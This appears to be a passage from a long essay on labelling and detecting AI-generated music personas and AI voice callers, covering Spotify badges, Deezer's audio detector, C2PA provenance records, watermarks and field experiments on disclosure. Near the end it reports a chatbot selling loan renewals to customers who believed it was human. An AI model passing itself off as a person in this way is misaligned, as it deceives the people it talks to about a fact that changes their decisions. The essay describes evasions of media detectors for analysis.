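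A dishonest producer can therefore easily avoid the badge by replacing the singer's portrait with a logo and keeping the invented biography, though the persona becomes less appealing without a face. A producer who wants to keep the face could hire a model to pose as the generated singer. The published definition wouldn't cover the photographs because they would be genuine, but listeners would still be misled about who was singing, as Milli Vanilli's fans were.

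### The rollout so far

On 20 October 2026, about five weeks after the badges began to appear, Spotify announced that it had labelled thousands of artist profiles. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) reports that the company had also removed more than 50 million slop and spam tracks from recommendations. In the same statement, Spotify admitted that AI detection tools have limits and that detection will get harder as generators improve, so it combines the tools with other signals, such as upload patterns. Hypebot still cited the October figure for labelled profiles in mid-November.

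"Thousands" is enough to show that Spotify is enforcing the rule, but not how many artists declared. Even a separate count for each label would be misleading, because artists who confirm a "Likely" label move into the declared group. To tell whether self-declaration is working, people outside the company need to know how many artists declared before Spotify contacted them, and how large their audiences were. The number of undeclared personas that reviewers have missed is harder to know, even for Spotify.

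Spotify has also not published figures on appeals, and no disputed label seems to have made the news. That is only mildly reassuring, because the reviews began with well-known profiles, for which reviewers have the most evidence and early mistakes should be rare. The risk of mistakes will grow as reviewers move on to smaller artists and as Spotify introduces the reporting tool it has promised listeners. People who decided that Jesse Lovelock's album was AI could then report their suspicions to the review team.

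A mistaken label could be expensive for a musician who depends on Discover Weekly. PPC Land pointed out in August that Spotify hadn't said how long appeals would take, or whether and when a successful appeal would return the artist to recommendations.

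## Declared credits and automatic detection: DDEX and Deezer

Spotify's AI Persona badge covers who the artist is, not how the music was made. To find that out, Spotify and Apple Music ask the people who supply each track, while the French streaming service Deezer analyses the audio.

### How a credit reaches the listener

Suppose a producer plays the guitars on a song and generates the lead vocal with Suno. The producer uploads the song to a distributor, a company that delivers music to the streaming services, and declares that the vocals used AI. The distributor copies this answer into the AI fields defined by DDEX, the consortium that has set the music industry's delivery formats since 2006. Spotify then lists the AI vocals in the Song Credits on its mobile app.

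Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits* describes Spotify's AI Credits, which cover lyrics, vocals, instrumentals and production. The beta began with customers of one distributor, DistroKid. Apple Music launched a similar system, Transparency Tags, in March 2026. Labels and distributors apply a tag when AI generated a material portion of the recording or the lyrics. The tags were optional at first, but Apple said it would later require them on new deliveries. A dishonest seller could still lie under that requirement, but would have to give a false answer rather than leave the field blank.

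The information can be lost at every step. The producer may not declare anything, and some distributors don't offer the fields yet. DDEX announced its working group on AI only in April 2025, and an earlier DDEX standard, for smart speakers, took two years to implement. Even when a credit is delivered, a listener has to open the Song Credits on a phone to see it. A missing credit could therefore mean that the music is human-made, that the artist didn't disclose AI use, or that the distributor had no field for it. Spotify warns users that "the absence of a credit doesn't mean AI wasn't used".

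Artists also have reasons not to declare. Water & Music's *Who's responsible for labeling AI music?* argues that even honest artists risk a public backlash, and the disclosure penalty that Friedrichsen and colleagues measured suggests this fear is reasonable. TuneCore and CD Baby also reject fully AI-generated tracks, so an uploader who truthfully declares one can't release it through them.

Still, Spotify receives tens of thousands of AI credits a day, so many artists declare AI use when doing so has little downside for them. But Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and Spotify probably receives many of the same tracks, since distributors usually supply several services. Spotify's credits also include songs that used AI for a single element. Many fully generated tracks therefore probably reach Spotify undeclared.

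### The traces that generators leave in the sound

In a typical music generator, one part composes the music as a compressed sequence of numbers, and another, the decoder, turns that sequence into sound. In 2025 Deezer's researchers published a detection method that relies on traces of the decoder rather than on the composition. Their second paper on the subject, *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), explains where the traces come from.

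The decoder expands a short sequence into tens of thousands of values per second. Many decoders do this in several stages, each of which inserts zeros between the existing values and then smooths the result with a short filter. Inserting zeros copies the signal's spectrum (its energy at each frequency) to higher frequencies at regular intervals. The signals inside a decoder usually have a strong peak at zero frequency, so every copy contains that peak too, and the filter is too short to remove all of the peaks.

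If a stage multiplies the number of values by k, starting from f values per second, peaks appear at 0, f, 2f and so on, up to half the new rate. That makes ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 peaks, or five when k is 8. Each later stage also copies the peaks from earlier stages. Encodec, an open-source decoder, has four stages that multiply by 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 in total. For sound with 48,000 values per second, the compressed sequence therefore has 48,000 ÷ 320 = 150 values per second. Peaks can appear every 150 Hz from 0 to 24,000 Hz, which gives 161 positions. They are usually too faint for people to hear.

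The theory implies that the positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design and not on the music it learned from. To check this, the researchers trained a decoder called DAC four times, twice on the same music with different random starting points and once each on two other collections. The peaks appeared in the same places every time, so a company can't remove them just by retraining the same design.

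The detector averages the spectrum over the whole track, which blurs the notes but leaves the peaks, since they stay at the same frequencies. It then subtracts the smooth background, keeps a band of high frequencies, and uses a simple statistical model to compare the remaining peaks with the patterns of known generators. In the researchers' tests, it correctly identified 99.97% of human tracks and every track from the versions of Suno and Udio it was trained on.

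*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) found similar regular peaks in a much larger collection, with music from ten generators. It also found unusual chord progressions and passages that no player could perform. Those clues might survive edits that move the peaks, although human producers of electronic music write unplayable parts too.

### What the detector learns to recognise

Deezer's first paper, *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025), explains why a detector needs carefully chosen training data. If most of the human examples were classical and most of the AI examples were pop, a model might learn to recognise classical music instead of AI. To avoid this, the researchers passed each of 25,000 human tracks through nine versions of four types of decoder. The originals and the reconstructions contained the same music in the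 same file format, so the decoder's traces were the only useful difference. The trained model was right 99.8% of the time. It also identified 99.9% of short excerpts from MusicGen, a complete generator that uses the Encodec decoder but whose output was not in the training data.

All the "AI" examples in the training data were therefore human performances that had gone through a decoder. A detector trained this way can show how someone produced the sound, but not who wrote or performed the music. The producer Josh Fawaz uses Suno to turn his deliberately bad singing into a polished vocal, which would probably carry Suno's traces. If a band learned a fully generated song and played it in a studio, the recording would have no such traces, and the detector would correctly label it a human recording even though AI had written the song.

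### Editing, re-recording and new generators

Afchar and colleagues tested their model on edits it was not trained on. The table shows the results for human tracks and for reconstructions by Encodec at its highest quality setting.

| Edit | AI reconstructions detected | Human tracks recognised as human |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Added reverberation | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| Changed duration, same pitch | 72.5% | 99.4% |
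| Added white noise | 23.0% | 99.9% |
| Low-quality MP3 | 7.0% | 99.3% |
| Pitch shifted by up to two semitones | 1.2% | 99.4% |
| Low-quality AAC | 0.8% | 99.7% |

The edits hid AI music from the model but did not make it label human music as AI. Afchar and colleagues think that the model detects known traces and labels music "human" when it finds none. This is reassuring for musicians, but a seller who wants to hide an AI persona needs only free audio software. The researchers did not test music played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. The closest edits in the table, reverberation and noise, had very different effects.

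A model trained on one type of decoder also usually detected almost nothing from the others. Afchar and colleagues' later detector, which looks for peaks, found only 39.8% of tracks from an unfamiliar version of Udio. Further training on a new edit or decoder could restore high accuracy, so they compared detection to antivirus software, which needs regular updates.

Speed changes are a particular problem because people make them for ordinary reasons, such as fitting a song to a TikTok video. Playing a track 10% faster raises every frequency by 10%, which moves the peaks away from the frequencies the detector checks. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), a project that included Deezer researchers, tested tracks at 0.7 to 1.4 times their normal speed. Its published scores imply that the older peak detector found fewer than 1 in 100 of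 the altered tracks from Suno v5.

The solution was to put the frequencies on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying every frequency by the same number then moves the whole pattern sideways without changing its shape, so the detector can slide a stored pattern along until it fits. By my calculation from the reported scores, this raised detection to about 58%, or about 98% if the training data included altered tracks.

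 That detector still found only about 16% of pitch-shifted Suno v5 tracks, and it needs retraining for each new generator.

Commercial detectors have similar weaknesses. *The AI music arms race* (2025) examined 30,000 tracks, 20,000 of them AI-generated. According to Dugelay and colleagues, it found that converting a file to a lower sampling rate, which removes all frequencies above about 11 kHz, was enough to make detectors, including the commercial product Ircam Amplify, misclassify many AI tracks as human-made.

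### How accurate Deezer's own tool is

Deezer reported in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that the tool it uses to detect AI music in its catalogue is 99.8% accurate. It estimated that the tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Deezer sells the tool to other companies, so it benefits from favourable figures, and outsiders can't easily check them.

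Outsiders can test the code that Deezer's researchers published. Oh (2026), in *ArtifactBench*, ran it on several hundred tracks, after using separate tracks to set a threshold that would wrongly flag at most 5% of human music. It detected 62% of the AI tracks and wrongly flagged 7% of the human ones. The averages hide large differences:

- **AI music:** the code detected 97% of the Suno tracks and 88% of the Udio tracks, but only 33% of a collection from nine other sources.
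- **Human music:** it wrongly flagged 2% of the tracks from an open music archive, but 21% of a small set from the web that Oh had chosen as difficult cases.

These results don't show how well Deezer's production tool works. According to *AI-Music Detection*, the notes to the published code (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025), the production tool has several additional layers and its results can differ significantly. The 21% figure also comes from only a few dozen tracks, and Oh seems to have developed the detector that came first in the test. But the test shows that an error rate measured on one collection of human music may not hold for another.

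### Deezer's figures for uploads and listening

Deezer counted about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and over 30,000 that September, when they made up 28% of deliveries, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reports about 75,000 a day for April 2026. By June the number was about 90,000, and on peak days AI tracks were more than half of all deliveries. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) repeated those figures for Deezer in October and added that the company had detected more than 42 million AI tracks since January 2025.

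Fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters typically use bots to play their own tracks and collect royalties. At 85%, genuine plays of AI music would be only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Deezer removes the tracks it detects from recommendations and editorial playlists, so the low share doesn't mean that listeners dislike AI music. The figures suggest that most uploaders are after royalties and have little need for a convincing singer. AI personas with real fans are probably a small part of the total.

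People still collect AI songs without noticing. In November 2026 Deezer reported that of more than 53,000 people who had switched to it from other services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying Ipsos survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two percentages come from different groups, so they don't show how many people were mistaken.

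The 57% figure also depends heavily on the error rate. If the tool wrongly flagged 0.1% of human-made tracks, and the errors were independent, a listener with 1,000 songs, all human-made, would have a 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, chance of at least one false flag. False flags alone could then explain Deezer's result. At the error rate Deezer claims, the chance is below 10%, so most of the 57% must be correct detections.

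### What false positives mean for a human artist

If Deezer receives about 90,000 AI tracks a day and these are about half of the total, it also receives about 90,000 other tracks. The tool's false positive rate determines how many of those it wrongly flags.

| Share of human tracks wrongly flagged | Tracks a day | Tracks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (the upper limit Deezer claims) | 9 | about 3,300 |
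| 0.1% | 90 | about 33,000 |
| 1% | 900 | about 330,000 |

Even at a 1% error rate, about 99% of the flags would be correct, because so many uploads are AI-generated. Listeners could therefore trust the label, but hundreds of musicians a day would still receive it by mistake. The label would be less reliable where AI music is rare. For example, Billboard uses Deezer's tool to check its charts, and if a chart of 100 songs contained one AI song, a 1% error rate would produce about one false flag for each correct one.

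When Deezer wrongly flags an artist's music, it labels the whole album as containing AI-generated content, and the artist can't switch the label off. Deezer labels albums to reduce errors, but a mistake affects every song on the album. Deezer also stops recommending the music. By the end of 2026 it plans to add a switch that hides AI tracks and the related artists from search results. Since July its policy has also been to delete AI tracks that nobody has played for six months. A wrongly flagged new artist could lose the recommendations that bring in listeners, get no plays, and then lose the tracks.

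Deezer did not describe an appeal process when it announced the deletions. Dugelay and colleagues warn that wrongly flagging a song can do irreparable financial and reputational harm, and recommend that a person review the evidence before a platform acts on a detector's score. Musicians could help by keeping the separate recordings of each instrument and early versions of the song as evidence of how they made it.

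Songs that mix human and AI elements are harder to judge. Deezer's label is for fully AI-generated music, but *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) treats measuring the share of AI-generated parts in a mixed track as an open problem. An artist who declares a generated backing track could get an accurate credit on Spotify and a misleading label on Deezer.

### Platforms that ban AI music

Some companies refuse AI music instead of labelling it. Bandcamp, a site where fans buy music directly from artists, announced in January 2026 that it would not allow music generated wholly or in substantial part by AI. It asked users to report suspected cases and reserved the right to remove music on suspicion alone. The distributors TuneCore and CD Baby apply their bans before the music reaches any streaming service. Other distributors accept AI tracks with some restrictions, so a rejected uploader can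 try one of those.

A company that bans AI-generated music still needs declarations or detection to find it. A ban also increases the penalty for disclosure. An operator who declares an AI persona on Spotify loses recommendations but can keep the music online, whereas on Bandcamp the persona would have to leave. The only AI personas left on a site with a ban are those that nobody has disclosed or caught, and buyers who trust the ban may be less suspicious of them than buyers on a site without one.

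User reports also put human musicians at risk of being wrongly reported, because most listeners can't reliably identify AI songs. Bandcamp can limit the damage by asking an accused artist for evidence before it removes anything. Its artists have more to lose than a place in a playlist, since their fans pay them directly.

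## Content Credentials, the C2PA standard for signed provenance

A DDEX credit depends on what an uploader chooses to declare. With Content Credentials, the software or camera that makes a file also records how the file was made, stores that record inside the file and signs it. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Sony and OpenAI. For AI personas, it matters mostly for the portrait. Without Content Credentials, Spotify's reviewers have to judge the portrait by eye and search for other evidence of a real person.

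### How a portrait gets its record

Suppose a producer invents a singer called Mara and makes her portrait with an image generator that supports the standard. The generator first writes assertions, which are statements about the file. Every record needs at least two assertions (C2PA, 2025). One lists actions such as "created" or "edited", and for Mara's portrait it would also name generative AI as the source. The other contains a hash of the picture.

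A hash is a fixed-length number that software calculates from a file's contents. The SHA-256 algorithm always produces 256 bits, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Because the record sits inside the file it describes, the calculation has to skip the bytes that hold the record, which C2PA calls the exclusion range:

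stored hash = SHA-256(all bytes of the file except the exclusion range)

The generator then gathers the assertions into a claim, which lists each one with its hash, so an assertion that is changed later will no longer match the claim. It signs the claim with a private key that only the generator's owner holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate links that key to the owner. C2PA keeps a trust list of the certificate authorities it accepts.

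The signature on Mara's portrait therefore belongs to the company that runs the generator. The producer's name need not appear anywhere in the record.

### What a checker finds later

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes a free website where anyone can upload a file and see its provenance record. The result depends on what people have done to the file since the generator signed it.

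| What happened to Mara's portrait | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the signer's certificate comes from the trust list | A "trusted" record |
| Nothing, but the signer isn't covered by the trust list | A "valid" record |
| The producer cropped it in a program that supports the standard | A new record that keeps the old one as its "parent" |
| The producer edited it in a program that left the old record in place | A failed check, because the hash no longer matches |
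| The producer took a screenshot, or re-saved it in a program that drops such data | "No Content Credentials found" |
| The producer took a screenshot and then opened it in a program that supports the standard | A valid new record, possibly with nothing about the generator |

The cryptography protects the record by making the check in the fourth row fail, but a producer who wants Mara to pass for human has no reason to tamper with the record, because taking a screenshot is easier and leaves no evidence. The last row follows from a choice in the standard. C2PA explains, using the example of a cropped picture, that the company that signs the new record implicitly vouches for any earlier unrecorded changes.

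C2PA's advice on files with missing records is not quite consistent. The deployment guide recommends treating them cautiously. The coalition's general explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust them, and adds that the standard isn't meant to create two classes of media. For now the explainer is closer to the truth, at least for musicians, because a human singer's publicity photo taken on an old phone would lack a record just as a screenshot of Mara would.

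### Watermarks and fingerprints

Watermarks and fingerprints can reconnect a file with a record it has lost. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the pixels or sound that people don't notice but software can read. It holds very little data, so it usually carries an identifier that points to the full record in an online database. A fingerprint is a number software calculates from what a picture looks like. Unlike a hash, it changes only slightly when someone resizes the picture, so a checker can calculate it again and search the database for a close match.

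*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) reserves its highest level of confidence for reading the signed record directly or following a watermark back to a valid signed record.

Google's SynthID, the most widely used watermark, also works on its own as a sign that an AI tool made or altered a file. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* put the number of marked items at over 20 billion since 2023, and Techlicious later reported more than 100 billion. OpenAI now embeds SynthID in its output too, according to the European Broadcasting Union's review of detection tools (EBU, 2026). But Google's and OpenAI's public checkers each detect only content from their own company's tools, and Meta uses a different watermark, Content Seal. Someone suspicious of Mara's portrait would have to try several checkers, and all of them would miss an image from a generator that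 adds no mark.

Watermarks survive ordinary handling better than records do, but detectors can still miss them after heavy cropping or in a photograph of a screen. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, generated 40 images with Meta's tool for Reuters. Meta's checker recognised all 40 originals but missed 22 (55%) after the reporters cropped each image to between a third and a half of its size. Cutting a square profile picture out of a typical upright portrait removes only about a third, so the checker would probably recognise a persona's picture more often. The EBU reviewers also saw SynthID's detector miss a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

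Someone can also forge a watermark, as C2PA acknowledges. This is the more worrying failure for honest musicians, because a forged mark on a real photograph would make a human singer look like an AI persona. Fingerprints have a milder version of the problem, since two similar pictures from one photo session might match the same record.

### What a valid record proves

A valid record shows that nobody has changed the protected part of the file since the holder of a particular key signed it. A trusted record is also signed with a certificate from an authority on C2PA's list. Neither result shows that the record's contents are true.

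Even an accurate record also does not establish whether someone is an AI persona. The statement "An AI model created this image" describes only how the image was made. It makes a persona more likely, but a human singer who prefers a generated portrait would have the same record. A camera that signs its pictures would not reveal that a person had been hired to pose as Mara, because the photographs would be genuine.

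Camera makers have dealt with one simpler trick, photographing a generated portrait on a monitor. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* uses depth information to verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat screen. This shows that somebody stood in front of the lens, but not who.

### Signing as a named person

The core standard leaves out the identity of people and organisations, mainly to protect privacy. A separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, has developed an extension that adds it. *Identity Assertion* describes how a named person or organisation uses their own credential to sign a list of the record's other assertions. The file then carries two signatures, one from the tool and one from the named party, which a reader can weigh separately.

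Suppose a human singer called Ruth Okafor adds an identity assertion to a publicity photo. Nobody could attach the same signature to a different photo, because what she signed is bound to that file. If her label, distributor and concert promoter all received pictures signed with the same credential, an imitator would struggle to release music under her name with a new picture. Such signatures would have helped Here We Go Magic, whose name someone used for an AI-generated track, if streaming services had checked them.

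The extension would help much less with invented singers. It lets someone prove control of a digital identity, but the strength of that proof depends on what the issuer of the credential checked. The Velvet Sundown controlled its official social media accounts, so it could have obtained a credential based on one of them. A credential based on a passport would show that a legal person had signed, but that person could be Mara's producer, truthfully vouching for a picture of somebody who doesn't exist. A trusted party would have to certify that the signer is the person in the picture and on the recording, which the extension doesn't require.

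A signed name would show who is responsible. For example, Telisha Jones could sign Xania Monet's portrait as its maker. But some artists have good reasons to stay anonymous. Masnick (2026) describes a warning from the human rights group WITNESS about a similar risk, where editing software collects a film-maker's name during installation and the signed record could then reveal a confidential source. If platforms came to expect signed names, a private musician like Jesse Lovelock would have to give up his privacy or face suspicion.

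### Who writes the records

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names the Leica M11-P, released in October 2023, as the first consumer camera to sign its pictures. Sony's cameras now sign still photographs but not video, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone also signs photographs. Adobe has built Content Credentials into its editing software. C2PA opened a product certification programme in June 2025. By May 2026 it had certified 54 products from 31 companies, and over 120 more companies were interested.

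OpenAI and Google write C2PA records into their AI-generated images. Meta used an older, unsigned metadata field when the publication Indicator tested it in March 2026. An EU requirement to mark AI output, in force since August, has pushed more companies to act. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has added signed records worldwide to the files its models generate.

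Music is less well covered. The standard supports MP3, WAV and AIFF files, and a provenance record can include the music industry's DDEX data, so in principle a song could arrive at Spotify with signed credits. But Spotify's AI Credits and Apple's Transparency Tags rely on what labels and distributors declare. In August 2026, Indicator looked for public detection tools from thirteen AI companies, including the song generator Suno and the voice company ElevenLabs, and found none from seven of them. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every image made by its own generator. OpenAI offers a checker that accepts audio, but it recognises only sound from OpenAI's own products.

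### Whether platforms keep and show them

A Content Credentials record helps the public only if the platform hosting the picture or video reads it and shows the result. In October 2025 the Washington Post posted one video from OpenAI's generator Sora to eight social platforms, and it reported in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) that all eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to click to open.

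Indicator's first audit, also in October 2025, covered more material. Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). In its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and found that every platform except Instagram had improved.

| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
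|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news media, worked out why the results were so uneven. IPTC found that Instagram seemed to read only the unsigned field that Meta's generator used, while LinkedIn read C2PA records but not that field. Pinterest checked both, but could interpret only OpenAI's simpler version of the C2PA record, not Google's. Most of these failures therefore come from a lack of coordination, which companies can fix if they want to. Indicator uploaded the files as an ordinary user would, without any deception, so the figures are little evidence of what happens when sellers remove the record on purpose.

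YouTube labels a video when a valid record indicates that AI made all of it, and EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust* explains that creators can't dispute a label based on such a record. An AI-generated music video for Mara would get this label if the producer uploaded the original file. A video the producer assembled from a still portrait and a generated song might not, since its record would come from the editing program.

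### Signed fakes and contradictory checks

In the best-known forgery, the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image as if the camera had taken it. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have made the signature worthless. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues later ran the picture through two certified checkers in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). Adobe's checker reported the signature as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed the revocation.

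Under the standard, checkers don't have to look for revoked certificates. C2PA gives privacy and practical reasons, since the check usually means contacting the certificate authority online. Golaszewski's team, most of whom work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, think this undermines everything else, because a thief who steals a signing key can go on using it. They found other weaknesses too:

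- **Dates:** nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp that shows when someone signed the file, so an attacker can replace it without breaking the signature.
- **Locations:** the Pixel 10 Pro puts a photo's GPS position in the exclusion range. The researchers changed the position in one photo, and a certified checker displayed the false one without a warning.
- **Expiry:** a picture from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had touched the file.

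C2PA's answer to the last point is that owners can add a fresh timestamp before the certificate expires, but an artist with twenty years of publicity photos probably won't remember to. Golaszewski and colleagues concluded that nobody should yet rely on the standard for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. They also noted that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard had adopted some of their suggestions, though version 2.4 had addressed none of their remaining concerns. Mara's producer doesn't need any of these attacks, because a screenshot is enough. The attacks matter more when an artist offers a signed photograph as proof of being human.

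Watermark checkers have also produced contradictory results. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini chatbot to check a picture that the White House had posted. Gemini first answered that the picture carried signs of Google's AI tools, but its third answer was that it did not. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, a report for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, described Gemini contradicting itself about one video in the same chat. The fault may lie in how the chatbot reports the result rather than in the watermark, but a user can't tell which.

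Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in October that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. An unknown singer with the same result might get Spotify's "Likely AI Persona" label and lack the politicians' access to the press to dispute it.

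### Whether viewers notice and what they conclude

Most platforms hide Content Credentials, so few people can be in the habit of using them. C2PA's deployment guide tells publishers to explain the "Cr" icon in plain language beside the picture, because most people won't recognise it.

Experiments therefore have to show people the records directly. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 595 people in the United States and Britain saw social media posts with provenance information. The research team included Adobe staff who work on the standard. The information often made people trust deceptive pictures less, especially when it showed that someone had combined several images. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest pictures. This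 is a real problem for honest artists, since platforms and ordinary software routinely damage records. Participants also tended to confuse the reliability of the record with that of the picture.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the field, similarly notes that a label drawing attention to a picture's source can lead viewers to take a valid provenance record as proof that the content is true. On a music profile, viewers could make the mistake of concluding from a badge on a signed photograph that the person in it sings the songs. The experiment by Feng and colleagues didn't test that inference, and it used pictures in a feed rather than artists whom people follow. But it suggests that a platform should describe exactly what it has verified, such as "taken with a camera", rather than use a general mark of authenticity.

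### Why a phone call has no such record

All of this depends on having a file. When a lender's software calls a borrower as Anna, the borrower receives a stream of sound, with no file to hold a provenance record. A hash would be useless because the network compresses the sound, often several times, and each compression changes the hash. The standard now covers live video streams, but only when the software at both ends supports it, and an ordinary telephone can't receive or display a signature. A watermark in Anna's voice might survive the harsh compression of a phone call, but the borrower's phone would still need a detector for that particular watermark.

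What phone networks can authenticate is the number. STIR/SHAKEN is a pair of linked standards that the United States has required large phone companies to use on the internet-based parts of their networks since June 2021. The company where a call starts attaches a signed token containing the calling number, the number called, the time and one of three grades:

| Grade | What the originating company vouches for |
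|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use this number |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use this number |
| C | It passed the call on, but can't vouch for its source |

The borrower's phone company checks the signature and may show the borrower a tick or a "verified" notice. This makes it harder for a fraudster to fake the lender's number. Older equipment along the route can drop the token, much as social platforms drop Content Credentials, so a genuine call can arrive without it.

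Even grade A does not show who or what is speaking. A lender that calls from its own number gets that grade whether the caller is an employee or Anna, and so can a swindler who rents a number legitimately. The Rich Call Data extension can add the company's name, its logo and the reason for the call, all signed. The borrower could then see which lender was responsible, as a viewer could with an identity assertion on a portrait. Neither the token nor the extension has a standard field for an AI voice, so the borrower learns that Anna is an AI only if the lender or Anna discloses it.

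## AI callers selling financial products and collecting debts: the field experiments

A phone call carries no record of whether the speaker is a person or an AI, so a lender that uses an AI voice like Anna's has to decide whether to tell people. Several research teams have worked with companies to find out what a company loses by telling them. Most of the people in these studies were making real decisions about a loan, a debt or a job, whereas most of the music experiments relied on volunteers' ratings.

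### Calls offering to renew a loan

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company in China to six groups. The company was phoning these customers, all existing borrowers, to offer a loan renewal. Two groups got a call from a human worker, inexperienced in one group and proficient in the other. The other four got a call from a chatbot, which disclosed that it was a chatbot before the conversation, after the conversation, after the customer's purchase decision, or not at all.

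The undisclosed chatbot, which customers took for a person, sold as many renewals as proficient workers and four times as many as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed its identity at the start, purchases fell by 79.7%. For every 100 renewals the undisclosed chatbot sold, the disclosed one would therefore have sold about 20, and an inexperienced worker about 25. A lender might still find a disclosed chatbot worth using, because it sells nearly as much as a beginner and costs almost nothing per call.

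These chatbots were much simpler than current voice models and only had to follow a script for a single offer. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a later study of debt collection, describes the offer as attractive and notes that Luo's team measured a single response, which came within a minute. In 2019, a script and a synthetic voice were apparently enough to pass for a good salesperson for about a minute. The result doesn't show that the chatbot could have explained the loan to a customer who had doubts. Current models can hold a much longer conversation, so an undisclosed one would probably sell at least as well. It is harder to predict whether disclosure would still reduce sales as much.

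### Why customers bought less

Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. They were curt with it, and some ended the call early. The fall in purchases remained after the researchers allowed for hang-ups and for people who didn't respond. The two perceptions correspond to ability and benevolence, two of the three qualities behind trust in Mayer and colleagues' model. The third, integrity, doesn't appear, which makes sense because the chatbot had disclosed what it was.

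*Machines vs. Humans* attributes the fall in sales to a subjective prejudice against machines, since the chatbot was objectively competent. It did sell well to people who thought it was human. But a customer may want to deal with a person for reasons unrelated to the quality of the sales pitch. An employee might notice that the customer can't afford the loan, or remember a promise made during the call. If knowing that the caller is a machine stops four out of five buyers from buying, customers clearly consider the fact important, and a lender that hides it is selling loans to people who would otherwise have refused them.

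A penalty this large gives lenders a strong reason not to disclose that a caller is an AI. Even if a lender lost all of its sales when it was found out, not disclosing would still bring in more on average unless the chance of being found out was above about 80%. For a lender that cares only about revenue, disclosure could be the better choice only if being found out led to losses beyond the sale, such as fines or customers leaving.

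Luo and colleagues suggested that companies disclose later, because a late disclosure reduced the penalty. This helps sales but defeats much of the purpose of disclosure, since the customer has already listened to the whole offer believing a person was making it. Disclosure after the purchase decision can't affect the purchase unless the customer cancels. As with exposure, the customer finds out too late, but from the seller, who may get some credit for honesty. A response within the first minute can't show whether these customers felt deceived, so a researcher would have to follow their later dealings with the lender.

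The penalty was also smaller among customers who had used AI before. Far more people have done so now than in 2019, so the average penalty may have shrunk. Luo also argued, in INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), that chatbots benefit customers because a company that saves on labour can charge less. If lenders do pass on the savings, they could mention the lower price in the disclosure and see whether customers still object.

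Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), a press release from Luo's university, quotes Luo as saying that sales can fall by nearly 80% if the chatbot discloses its identity or if the customer realises it is a robot. The experiment tested only the first of these, because the researchers could randomly assign disclosure but not whether customers realised on their own. Customers who work it out themselves also learn that the company didn't tell them, so the effect on sales could be quite different.

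### Truck drivers and a chatbot that says "uh"

A later experiment in China found a much smaller penalty. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with YunYou Freight, a platform that matches trucks with loads. Its chatbot dispatcher phoned 11,000 randomly assigned drivers, asked whether they still drove a certain route, described a load and checked whether the truck was empty. If a driver asked about the price, the chatbot said somebody would discuss it later.

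The online appendix by Xu and colleagues includes sample calls from each group. In the control group, the chatbot introduced itself only as "the dispatcher". In the disclosure group, it first called itself the company's "AI customer service" (literally "intelligent customer service" in Chinese) and then "the dispatcher". This is a gentler disclosure than "you are talking to a machine". The driver in the sample call asked what the matter was and carried on normally.

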